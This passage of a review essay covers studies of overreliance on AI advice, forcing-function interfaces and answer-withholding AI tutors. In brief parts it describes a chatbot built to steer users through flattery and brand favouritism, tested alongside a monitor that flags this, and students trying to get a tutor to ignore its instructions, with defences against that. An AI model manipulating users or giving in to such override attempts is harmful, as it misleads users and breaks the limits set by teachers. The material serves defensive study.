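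The philosopher Neil Levy (2022), in *What does the CRT measure?*, defends deference in the test that Shaw and Nave adapted. The wording of the bat-and-ball question hints at 10 cents, and Levy argues that some people who give this answer are accepting what they take to be the question writer's recommendation. Since people learn much of what they know by taking others' word for it, their reasoning can be sound even though the hint leads them to a wrong answer. If intuition were the main cause, people who give the tempting answers should score higher on a questionnaire about trusting their intuition, but Levy points out that they do not.

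The argument applies more directly to a chatbot, which states its answer outright. Someone whose assistant has usually been right has good evidence for believing it, and participants in these experiments did not know that researchers had arranged for it to fail. Marcoccia and colleagues say that relying on their assistant could not be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because it was usually wrong. But whether relying on it was sensible depends on what their participants knew, and they had no feedback to warn them.

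The results do suggest that some people doubted the assistant's advice. When wrong answers cost money, people asked for advice on an average of 4.9 questions out of six, compared with 5.4 when nothing was at stake. The advice was the same in both cases, so some people were apparently willing to consult the assistant when nothing was at stake, but less willing when they could lose money.

### Rare and costly errors

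An assistant can be above the break-even point on average but below it on the questions where people most need to judge for themselves. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence and got only 46 (38%) right. When people saw the model's two most likely answers, their accuracy rose by 17 points on the questions it had got right but did not clearly improve on the others. People who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

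*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a similar pattern in fact-checking. When the AI was less confident about a claim, the types of help that benefited people most when the AI was right also harmed them most when it was wrong, so they did not improve accuracy overall.

The break-even calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad, although a wrong answer about a film does little harm and a wrong drug dose can kill someone. In an invented example, an assistant is wrong once in 100 answers, and a three-minute check catches half of its mistakes. Checking 100 answers takes five hours and catches half a mistake on average, so catching one mistake takes ten hours. That would be a waste of time for film questions but might well be worthwhile for drug doses. If the assistant were wrong only once in 1,000 answers, catching one mistake would take 100 hours. Someone who stopped checking would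 usually save time and lose nothing, but each remaining mistake could do as much damage as before.

Checks may also become less effective as errors become rarer. People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found this among people labelling images. In one of its studies, where 10% of the images contained the target, pooling the judgments of up to seven people raised the miss rate. If most people miss a rare case, a majority vote will usually miss it too, and adding more voters makes that more likely.

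## Interfaces that prompt people to check

Some people who followed a wrong answer in Shaw and Nave's experiments could have caught the mistake, because they would have solved the puzzle alone. Designers have tried to prompt people to check answers with cognitive forcing functions. The idea comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis to interrupt a hasty first guess.

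| Design | What the user has to do | Why it might help |
|---|---|---|
| Answer first | Choose an answer, then see the assistant's and revise if they wish | The user has something to compare the advice with |
| Wait | Look at the problem for a set time before the advice appears | The user may form a guess in the meantime |
| Ask to see it | Click a button to get the advice | People may resist advice less when they have asked for it |
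| Question it | Name an assumption behind the advice, or say how it could fail | The user has to look at the reasons as well as the conclusion |
| Partial explanation | Work out the part of the reasoning that the assistant left out | The user cannot take a full explanation as a sign that the answer is right |

Some of these designs are easier to evade than others. Users can look at their phones during a delay, but if they must answer before seeing the AI's answer, they have to choose something.

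### An experiment with photographs of meals

Most later work builds on an experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated assistant identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time. Otherwise it overlooked it and suggested replacing one that was already low in carbohydrates.

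The 199 people in the analysis answered questions in two blocks, with a different interface in each. Some interfaces had no AI. Others showed the assistant's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also included a note when the assistant's confidence was low. Three used a forcing function, which meant people had to do one thing before they saw the suggestion, either answer the question themselves, wait 30 seconds or click. The researchers found no significant differences among these three and reported their results together.

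| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the assistant was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the assistant's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

When the assistant was wrong, showing its suggestion immediately lowered people's accuracy by 41 points compared with working alone. The forcing functions recovered 19 of those points but barely changed accuracy across all the questions. The assistant was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the table implies that accuracy on the other three-quarters fell from about 72% to 67%. This suggests that people also rejected more good advice.

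This trade-off gets worse as assistants improve. If forcing functions raise people's accuracy by 19 points when the assistant is wrong and lower it by 5 when the assistant is right, they raise average accuracy only while the assistant is right less than about 79% of the time. With an assistant that was right 95% of the time, they would lower average accuracy by nearly 4 points. The 5-point loss is a rough estimate, and people might behave differently with a better assistant, but a prompt on every answer is hard to justify when few answers are wrong.

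People in Buçinca and colleagues' study also said the forcing designs were more complex, and those who trusted and liked an interface less tended to do better with it when the assistant was wrong. The researchers see a trade-off between what works and what people will accept. However, checking may have caused some of the distrust, since a person who notices mistakes has a good reason to trust the assistant less.

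The experiment provides little evidence about the least engaged users because the researchers excluded 49 of the 260 recruits for repeatedly choosing ingredients that were not on the plate.

### Whether people who like to think gain more

Buçinca and colleagues anticipated that an interface demanding more thought might mainly help people who already enjoy thinking. They measured this trait, called need for cognition, with a four-item questionnaire and split participants at the median. The results below are for questions the assistant got wrong.

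| Result | High need for cognition, shown at once | High, forcing function | Low need for cognition, shown at once | Low, forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the wrong suggestion | 77% | 57% | 50% | 37% |
| Chose a different wrong ingredient | 16% | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Found the right ingredient | 8% | 29% | 9% | 26% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 2% | 11% | 3% | 6% |

The researchers concluded that forcing functions helped the high group more and could therefore widen inequality. Overreliance fell by 20 points in the high group, which was statistically significant, and by 13 points in the low group, which was not. But they did not report a test of whether the two changes differed. Their published statistics imply that the 7-point difference has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Overreliance also fell by about 26% in both groups,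 relative to where each started.

The evidence of a widening gap is a little stronger for the complete task of finding the ingredient and choosing the best replacement. Forcing functions raised success by 9 points in the high group and 3 in the low group. The difference between these gains is about 1.4 times its standard error, so it falls short of conventional significance.

The table also shows why a low rate of overreliance can be misleading. People who were less fond of thinking followed fewer wrong suggestions, but they made more mistakes of their own and found the right ingredient about as rarely as the others. Someone who picks almost at random from a list of ten will seldom agree with the assistant, whether it is right or wrong.

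The drop in trust and liking came from the high group. Their average trust rating fell from 3.89 to 3.56 out of 5 with forcing functions, while the low group's stayed at 3.93. If that pattern holds elsewhere, the people who gain most from these designs may be the first to switch them off. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* also warns that users typically abandon demanding systems in everyday settings, though professionals in healthcare or law may tolerate them.

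Some later studies have had similar results. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by Sander de Jong and colleagues, reports two experiments with partial explanations, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and another in which 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People with a high need for cognition benefited more from explanations. That finding covers explanations in general, so it does not show that withholding part of an explanation caused the difference in benefit.

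Vejandla and colleagues (2025) had 373 people judge psychiatric patients' risk of violence with the help of biased AI recommendations. According to the summary by Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. One possible reason is that the bias is visible only when someone compares many patients. A recommendation that overstates one patient's risk may look reasonable, so thinking longer about it would do little good.

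Communications of the ACM also describes a larger experiment at Beijing Normal University on how sceptical people are of ChatGPT's answers. The experiment again found more benefit for people who already tend to reason. These results make it plausible that prompts to check answers help motivated people more, but they do not establish how much more, and an experiment with mazes found a sign of the opposite.

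### When checking is easier than solving

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) explain overreliance as a choice, though not always a conscious one. A person can solve the problem alone, check the assistant's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting takes no effort but risks a mistake. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier than solving the problem. The researchers argue that earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because reading them took about as much effort as doing the task.

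They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated assistant named the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted a path to the exit it named. When that exit was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could spot the mistake by following the path, without solving the maze.

In the first study, the highlighted path reduced overreliance in large mazes, where finding the way alone was hard, but not clearly in small or medium ones. In the second, the assistant listed its path as directions, such as "left, up, right, up". People followed wrong answers more often than with the highlighted path, and about as often as with no explanation. The list contained the same information, but people had to trace it through the maze themselves.

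The third study made mistakes almost impossible to miss by changing the path's colour after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that condition followed a wrong answer, but it had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong answers, so the true rate could still be several per cent. The comparison groups also came from the earlier studies, so people were not all randomly assigned at the same time.

In the fourth study, each of 114 people worked at two pay rates, 1 cent and 50 cents per correct maze. They followed fewer wrong answers at the higher rate, much as people did with pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's puzzles. On the statistical model's scale, however, the highlighted path had more than twice the effect of the extra pay. In the fifth study, people put a higher money value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

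Vasconcelos and colleagues expected need for cognition to change how much explanations helped in the large mazes, but found no clear evidence that it did. In an unplanned analysis of the medium mazes, explanations helped people with a low need for cognition more. A highlighted path may suit people who would rather not think hard because it removes effort, whereas a forcing function adds it. That would explain why the maze and meal results differ, but the unplanned analysis needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

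### What this means for people who know less

The mazes needed no special knowledge, and the experiments with meals, networks and grammar divided people by their liking for thought instead of by what they knew. The cost-benefit account can still be extended to prior knowledge. Checking is worth the effort when:

chance of an error × chance of catching it × value of a right answer > cost of checking

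In an invented example, two students use an assistant that is wrong 20% of the time, and each would spend up to 10 minutes to turn a wrong answer into a right one. The stronger student needs one minute to check an answer and catches 90% of errors, so checking is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 minutes on average, more than the minute it takes. The weaker student needs four minutes and catches half of the errors, so checking is worth only 1 minute on average and accepting the answer makes sense.

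The stronger student would check whenever the assistant's error rate was above 11%, and the weaker student only when it was above 80%. Between those rates, only the stronger student would check, even if both were equally motivated. Below 11%, neither would check, so a more accurate assistant could close the gap in checking by making both students stop.

Higher stakes would not quickly close the gap either. With an error rate of 20%, a right answer has to be worth about 6 minutes of a student's time before the stronger student checks, and 40 minutes before the weaker one does. A modest reward for accuracy could therefore widen the gap by getting only the stronger student to check. But if an explanation let both students catch 90% of errors in half a minute, both would check whenever the error rate was above about 6%.

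Answering first raises a different difficulty. Suppose the assistant gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and that the stronger student would get 90 right alone and the weaker student 40. If each student's mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, and they never give the same wrong answer as the assistant, the results are as follows.

| When student and assistant disagree | Stronger student | Weaker student |
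|---|---|---|
| Number of disagreements | 28 | 68 |
| Student is right | 18 | 8 |
| Assistant is right | 8 | 48 |
| Both are wrong | 2 | 12 |

Disagreeing with the assistant gives a stronger student good reason to suspect the assistant, but it usually means that a weaker student has made a mistake. After enough practice, the weaker student might sensibly accept the assistant's answer every time, and answering first would then prevent no errors. Answering first could still help the student learn, as it helped Ruth, whose first answer to the disease problem was badly wrong. But these experiments mostly measure decisions made with the assistant, which would not show such learning.

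An assistant could instead comment on the person's own reasoning, so that a weaker student would find out which step had failed. *AI Help Me Think but for Myself* compared an assistant of this kind with one that recommended investments. People made slightly better decisions when the AI built on their own reasoning. The recommending assistant took less effort to use and gave them more new ideas.

### Tests with written plans and live chats

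A question about a meal or a maze has one right answer, but an assistant often produces a plan and several pages of text. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group chose a step in the plan and said what the AI had assumed in proposing it. Another picked the most important step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and the fourth had no prompt. Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers recorded whether the feedback identified the error.

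People prompted to consider assumptions missed fewer errors than people given a "what-if" prompt to consider what might fail (adjusted p = 0.008), but neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompt. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance, but their main comparison shows only that it worked better than the what-if prompt, and the what-if group had the highest overreliance. Prompting people to consider both assumptions and what might fail brought no clear benefit.

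A regression in the appendix adds to the uncertainty because, as printed, it shows the assumptions group judging the drafts least accurately, the opposite of the raw results. The researchers probably coded the outcome backwards, since the regression also shows people doing better on tasks with planted errors, when they actually did worse. Even if they did code it backwards, the appendix reports conflicting results on whether the assumptions group differed from the group with no prompt (p = 0.002 in one test and 0.33 in another).

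The two prompts also differed in how much help they gave. People in the assumptions group could choose from possible assumptions that GPT-4o had written for each step, while the what-if group had to imagine the consequences of a failure themselves. The assumptions prompt therefore left people with less checking to do, and they rated it as the least mentally demanding. This is consistent with the maze results, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of easier checking from the effect of thinking about assumptions.

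Ghosh and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that the prompts' effect on accuracy depended on people's traits, including need for cognition. Each group had only 45 to 60 people, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a separate program that monitors live chatbot conversations and warns users when the chatbot seems manipulative, for example when it flatters them or favours a brand. They tested it on 150 people, who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards certain choices. People followed 71.7% of these recommendations without the program, and 53.7% when it warned them at the moment of steering.

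Another group had to write a response to each warning before continuing. They followed 63.0% of the recommendations, which did not differ significantly from the group with plain warnings or the group with none. With about 30 people in each group, the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction. Lessons about manipulation, given before the chat, also did not significantly reduce compliance.

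In every condition, more than half of people flagged none of the manipulative messages themselves, even though the timely warnings changed what people chose. The program detected the manipulation for them, which could help people who know too little to notice a problem but leaves them dependent on a second system that can also be wrong.

Other designs have had very little testing. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, built an interface that shows writers how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. It seemed to make people more aware of what they had reused, but only four people tried it.

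### Fewer mistakes or a smaller gap

The best evidence for reducing mistakes is for designs that make an error easy to see. In the large mazes, highlighted paths reduced overreliance and raised overall accuracy, while the forcing functions in the meal experiment reduced overreliance without raising overall accuracy. Designs that make errors visible are also the most promising way to narrow the gap, because they require the least from people who know little or dislike effort. In the third maze study, nobody followed a wrong answer, so there was no gap in overreliance.

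Such designs are hardest to build where people most need them. A program that can detect when a path crosses a wall could reject the path before anyone sees it, but there may be no program that can reliably mark the faulty step in a legal argument or a diagnosis. An interface can still make checking faster, for example by linking a claim to the passage cited for it or running a test on a piece of code. But the user needs some knowledge to judge whether the passage supports the claim or the test covers the right cases.

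Forcing functions can put the two aims in conflict. In the meal experiment, they raised the share of complete successes against wrong advice from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Taken at face value, both groups did better and the gap between them widened. Without the forcing functions, the groups would have been more equal, but nearly everyone would have been misled. An employer who needs every reviewer to catch errors would want to know the low group's rate, 6%, which an average across both groups would hide.

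Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only where they are likely to improve the decision, and perhaps making them stricter for people who are less inclined to think. The first idea fits their figures, since a prompt does the most good when the answer is likely to be wrong. But it only works if the assistant can detect when it is uncertain, and people may start to assume that any answer without a prompt is correct. The second idea would need a trial that compares stricter and milder prompts among people with a low need for cognition. If these people lack knowledge rather than inclination, a stricter prompt would only make them spend longer on a check they cannot do.

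Researchers have mostly tested these designs in single sessions (de Jong 2026, *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*), so nobody knows whether the designs preserve people's skills over months of use. People may also start clicking through the prompts without reading them after seeing them many times. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite computer security research in which people paid less attention to a warning the more often they saw it, though changing its appearance slowed the decline.

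## Tutors that withhold answers and guide reasoning

Some tutors never show the answer, unlike interfaces that show it and prompt people to check it. If Daniel pasted the disease problem into one of these tutors, it might ask what he had tried, and then how many people in a group of 1,000 would have the disease. He would have to work out that number and every later step himself.

This design makes it harder to accept answers passively. It would narrow the gap if weaker students copy more than stronger ones, or have more to learn from each step. But it could widen the gap if weaker students cannot answer the tutor's questions.

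### Two versions of GPT-4 in a Turkish school

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested both kinds of assistant on nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the study in 2025. About fifty mathematics classes in three grades had four 90-minute sessions each. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took a closed-book exam without a computer. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades.

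The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practice with only their textbook and notes, with a plain GPT-4 chat as well, or with a guarded tutor built on the same model. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for both assistants. The plain chat was told to help students through the problem and follow their instructions, so it usually gave the solution when asked.

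The guarded tutor had to ask what the student had done so far and give no help until the student explained. It then had to point out any mistake and reveal as little as possible. A hint could include the next step but never the full solution, even if the student told the tutor to ignore its instructions. If a student proposed an answer, the tutor said whether it was right.

Teachers also gave the tutor a correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. According to its notes, the tutor should start by asking what the student knew about the slopes of parallel lines, and correct anyone who thought the slope was 2 instead of 2/3.

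The table shows the control group's averages and adds the estimated effect of each assistant.

| Average score out of 100 | Practice | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chat | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Guarded tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

Practice scores were 48% higher with the plain chat and 127% higher with the guarded tutor than in the control group, which used a textbook and notes. On the exam, students who had used the plain chat scored 17% lower than the control group, a loss of about 0.19 SD. Those who had used the guarded tutor scored about the same as the control group, so the guardrails removed the harm but didn't help students learn more. The 95% confidence interval for the tutor's effect runs from a loss of 3.0 points to a gain of 2.1, so any benefit was probably smaller than 0.08 SD.

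The guarded tutor changed how students behaved. In the first session with the plain chat, 38% of students' opening messages on a problem repeated the question and 29% asked for the answer, and these remained the two most common openings throughout. By the fourth session with the guarded tutor, the most common opening message was an attempted answer (24%). This apparently active use brought no gain on the exam. Some of the attempts may have been guesses, since the tutor confirmed right answers. Students who reached a solution through a series of hints may also have been unable to find the steps alone.

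The guarded tutor's larger practice gain probably came mostly from the teachers' solutions. When the researchers asked the plain chat "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. On problems where the plain chat made no errors, they estimate it raised practice scores by 36 points, about as much as the guarded tutor did. Current assistants rarely fail at school mathematics, so a plain chat would now probably match the tutor during practice.

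Bastani and colleagues conclude that the loss on the exam came mainly from copying without understanding, rather than from wrong answers that taught students bad methods. When the plain chat tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students did not do clearly worse on the matching exam problem. They also copied its arithmetic slips about as readily as its errors of method, although the slips should have been easier to catch.

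Students misjudged how they had done. After the exam, those who had used the plain chat rated their learning and performance no lower than the control group rated its own. Those who had used the guarded tutor thought they had done better, but they had not. Even high-achieving students were too optimistic, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where several of the researchers work.

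### Whether the guarded tutor narrowed the gap

The researchers had planned to compare students with above-median and below-median grades from the previous year. Each figure below is the effect of an assistant compared with a textbook and notes.

| Effect in points out of 100 | Lower grades | Higher grades | Interaction effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat, practice | +17.8 | +10.1 | −7.7 |
| Plain chat, exam | −4.2 | −6.8 | −2.6 |
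| Guarded tutor, practice | +38.0 | +34.3 | −3.7 |
| Guarded tutor, exam | −1.4 | +0.5 | +1.9 |

The plain chat narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker students in assisted performance, but had no statistically significant effect on the gap in exam scores. If anything, stronger students lost more on the exam, which doesn't fit well with the idea that prior skill protects people from copying.

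The exam interaction for the guarded tutor is 1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.5. The true effect could plausibly range from narrowing the gap by 3 points to widening it by nearly 7 (a quarter of a standard deviation). Although this is one of the larger trials of a tutor that withholds answers, it cannot rule out a change in the gap that a school would care about.

Time spent studying outside class is a rough measure of motivation. Students who studied more than the median gained 1.8 exam points from the guarded tutor, while the others lost 2.5. The difference falls just short of conventional significance (p < 0.1). Bastani and colleagues ran six such comparisons on the exam, splitting students by grades, private tutoring and study time for each of two assistants. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one result this strong nearly half the time.

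They also measured how unequal scores were within each class. Both assistants reduced inequality during practice, but neither had a clear effect on inequality in exam scores. They used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is based on each student's share of the class's total marks, so it falls when everyone gains the same number of points, even though the gaps between students stay the same. This may explain part of the reduction during practice, so the split by grades is a better guide to whether the gap narrowed.

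### Stepping in after a mistake

*Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) tested a tutor that started a conversation after every attempt, whereas the guarded tutor waited for students to ask for help. The researchers recruited 400 American adults online who had all failed a screening question about writing an equation for a fence. Each person tried three practice problems, such as one about a fence with a gate, and had to submit an equation for each before getting any help. The experiment compared what happened after those attempts.

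A quarter of the participants saw only the correct equation, and another quarter also read a standard explanation. The third group read the standard explanation plus a few sentences from a language model about their own mistake. The last group talked to a Socratic tutor, which teaches by asking questions. If someone wrote x + 2y = 500 for a yard with a 10-foot gate, the tutor might first ask for the perimeter without a gate, then ask how the gate changed the amount of fencing. After six replies without a correct equation, it gave the answer and explained it.

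| Feedback | Harder versions of the practice problems | Problem combining several skills | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 41% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Explanation of own mistake added | 42% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutor | 54% | 42% | 13.3 |

With the Socratic tutor's help, people corrected 64% of their mistakes (131 of 206). On harder versions of the practice problems, they scored 9 percentage points (0.24 SD) higher than the average of the two groups that read explanations. This result was only just significant (p = 0.048), but the researchers had predicted no benefit, so they were not looking for this result. Personalised explanations had no detectable benefit over standard ones, and the Socratic tutor had no clear benefit on the problem that combined several skills.

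Part of the 9-point advantage comes from the poor scores of people who read personalised explanations. The Socratic tutor's lead over the standard explanation alone was only 6 points, which could easily be due to chance. People also spent about six more minutes with the tutor, enough for almost three more practice problems at the pace of those who saw only the correct answer. Asher and colleagues say the extra practice might have helped as much, although they expect the tutor to remain better for people with many gaps in their knowledge. Everyone took the final test in the same session, so the study didn't measure how long the benefit lasted.

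The experiment provides weak evidence that the tutor narrows the gap. The researchers used partial credit on the screening question as a pretest score. Their estimates imply that the tutor raised scores by about 11 points among people who had earned no credit, and by almost nothing among those who had earned two-thirds of the credit. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23). Since everyone had got the screening question wrong, the experiment also provides little evidence about people who already knew the material.

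The groups differed more clearly in how the session felt. People with the Socratic tutor found it less draining and less frustrating than those who read explanations, even though their sessions took nearly twice as long. The tutor reduced perceived effort more for people with lower pretest scores (p = 0.03). If the same holds over weeks of study, beginners might be more willing to continue.

Asher and colleagues also asked people beforehand how confident they were in mathematics and how interesting they found it. They did not report whether either trait affected how much the tutor helped, but they have published the data, so other researchers could check. This would be useful to know because the adults who most dislike mathematics may be the most likely to copy answers when they can.

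### What raises the average

Several other trials found that AI tutors improved learning, but the results depend heavily on what the tutor replaced. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that they do under some conditions. It gives no average effect because the studies differ too much in their students, comparisons and tests.

OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a randomised trial of study mode, a ChatGPT setting that guides students with questions and checks their understanding. More than 300 college students prepared for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Two groups used slightly different versions of study mode, and a third used Google and YouTube with AI summaries turned off. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, which would turn a score of 60 into 69. Neuroscience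 scores did not clearly differ, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

These early results from the product's maker include everyone offered study mode, however little they used it, so they are a fair test of offering it to students. But nobody in the trial used ordinary ChatGPT, so the gain could have come from having any chatbot at all. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with ordinary AI also learned more than those without it. To show that guidance matters, OpenAI would need to compare study mode with the same model in its usual setting. The company collected baseline quizzes and asked about study habits and academic confidence, but it reports only average scores, so the effect on the gap is unknown.

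*AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), by Kestin and colleagues, reports a physics trial at Harvard that compared a specially designed AI tutor with a more demanding alternative, a class in which instructors had students solve problems and discuss them. The 194 students were split into two groups. One learned about surface tension with the tutor while the other went to class, and the next week they switched for a lesson on fluid flow, according to the preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*.

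Students at Harvard learned over 0.7 standard deviations more with the tutor than in class, and typically finished in 49 minutes instead of about 60. This is a far larger benefit than in Turkey, where students used a tutor to practise material that a teacher had just reviewed. At Harvard the tutor taught the lesson, and students could work at their own pace, while the class moved together. Slower students might gain most from setting their own pace, but the published comparison is between typical students in the two settings, and even the weakest physics students at Harvard are strong students.

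*StudentBench* (2026) gave students an hour of tutoring for the GRE, an American test for graduate-school applicants, with one of 13 AI tutors or an expert human, and compared them with students who had no tutoring. One AI tutor produced gains statistically equivalent to the human's (p = 0.044), at about 1/918 of the cost per point gained. With 13 AI tutors tested, this result could be partly luck. The low price may matter more for the gap than the test scores, because richer families can already pay for human tutors. In the Turkish school, 62% of students had private tutoring. A cheap AI tutor could reduce the advantage of private tutoring, provided that students without private tutors used it as effectively as those with them.

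A tutor can also guide students by choosing what they work on. Chung, Zhang and Kung (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All the students had a chatbot tutor, but for some, an algorithm used their conversations to choose the next practice problem. Those students scored 0.15 SD higher than the others on a final exam taken without AI, apparently because they were more engaged. Choosing problems to suit each student should help those who fall behind in the standard sequence, but we can't tell from the average gain whether it did.

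### How a system withholds an answer

Telling a model to withhold the answer does not always work. Students can plead, claim a teacher's permission or ask for the answer in code. *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor for two undergraduate programming courses that uses an eight-rung ladder to limit help.

| Rung | The most help the tutor may give |
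|---|---|
| 0 | Encouragement |
| 1 | A clearer statement of the problem |
| 2 | A pointer to the relevant concept or lecture slide |
| 3 | A leading question about the next step |
| 4 | A description of the approach in words |
| 5 | A worked example of a different problem |
| 6 | An outline of the program with the key lines left blank |
| 7 | The complete solution |

For every message, ordinary code sets the highest rung the tutor may use. It bases this limit on the student's record of mastered topics and never receives the wording of the request, so a student can't talk the system into raising it. Only an instructor can unlock the top rung.

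The language model then drafts a reply within that limit. A second program removes any solution code from the draft, including code disguised by encoding. On risky turns, a separate language model checks whether the draft stays within the limit and can send it back for revision. This separate model receives the draft but not the student's message, which makes it harder for a student to manipulate.

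The limit on help is higher for students who have mastered less and falls as they improve, so the design provides scaffolding in the full sense. The guarded tutor in Turkey gave weaker students more help only if the model assessed them as still struggling. A student could perhaps fail questions on purpose to get more help. Students who show the tutor faulty code can always get help up to rung 4, because someone who has written a program needs a real hint about what is wrong with it.

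Pisan tested the system on scripted students. Some asked honest questions, and others demanded answers or tried to trick it. In the first run, the tutor stayed within its limits on only about 77% of turns. The system was also too restrictive, with the judge rejecting 43% of the tutor's replies to honest questions. Pisan recorded the reason for each rejection and fixed the causes one at a time. Early leaks were fragments of code. In a later one, the tutor followed the ban on code but described in words exactly which symbol was wrong.

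In the final run, the tutor stayed within its limits every time, and the judge sent back none of its replies to honest questions. But a run had only about two dozen turns, so the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. No real students took part, so the results show that the system can withhold answers, but not that anyone learns more from it. Pisan plans to test students without the tutor two weeks after a course unit and compare them by their starting ability, which would address the gap directly.

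### Students who stay stuck

A tutor that withholds answers still needs some other way to help. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) compares different tutors' replies to 150 moments when chemistry students were stuck. With a short instruction to guide students without giving the answer, the model asked a question every time. A tutor with detailed teaching instructions also gave hints, addressed mistakes and confirmed what was right. The short instruction is close to what a student or teacher might type into an ordinary chatbot.

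They then studied 1,260 real sessions with the detailed tutor. When students first became stuck, they gave a fully correct answer on their next turn 40% of the time. From the sixth stuck turn onward, this fell to 19%. Questions helped most at the start and less the longer students stayed stuck, while addressing the mistake became more helpful. After one of the tutor's planned questions had failed, 28% of students recovered on the next turn if the tutor asked another, compared with 40% if it addressed the mistake instead.

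The tutor chose its replies based on what students wrote, so the more successful types of reply may have gone to the easier cases. Students who were still stuck after six turns probably also knew less to begin with. A correct next answer doesn't prove that a student learned, since the student may be repeating what the tutor just revealed. Ahtisham and colleagues adjusted for the type of difficulty and the stage of the problem but had no measure of prior knowledge, so their data cannot show which students benefited from each approach.

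The results suggest how a tutor that only asks questions could widen the gap. In an invented example, a stronger student answers each guiding question correctly half the time and a weaker student a fifth of the time, so on average the stronger student needs two questions to complete a step and the weaker student needs five. In the same hour, the weaker student completes far fewer steps and is more likely to give up.

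Now suppose the tutor explains the step after two failed questions. The averages fall to 1.5 questions for the stronger student and 1.8 for the weaker one, so they move through the material at nearly the same speed. But the tutor explains 64% of the steps to the weaker student and only 25% to the stronger one. The weaker student covers more topics while doing less of the reasoning, the same trade-off that Lehmann and colleagues found when students could copy from ChatGPT. An easier first problem might help more than either approach if the student lacks knowledge the lesson requires.

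One in five sessions ended before the student reached the calculation. In these sessions, the tutor often returned to the same kind of question. After students had begun to plan a solution, 60% of the next turns went back to identifying the relevant concepts, compared with 18% among students who reached the calculation. The tutor had instructions to give increasingly specific hints after a wrong answer, but evidently that was not enough to get these students past identifying the concepts.

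### Whether the habit lasts

Students will not always have a tutor that refuses to give answers, but guided practice could help them long after a course ends if it also taught them to use an ordinary assistant actively. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) tested whether guided practice taught this in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. They randomly gave students one of two tutors for three laboratory sessions over six weeks. One was Socratic. The other made students improve requests that were vague or only asked for a solution, and then answered the improved requests.

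Students then spent three weeks on a project and could use a course chatbot without either restriction. The researchers sorted 52 of the students by the kinds of messages they sent.

| Main use of the unrestricted chatbot | Had the Socratic tutor | Had the request-improving tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding ideas or code | 13 | 4 |
| Getting code written | 14 | 11 |
| Finding and fixing errors | 2 | 8 |

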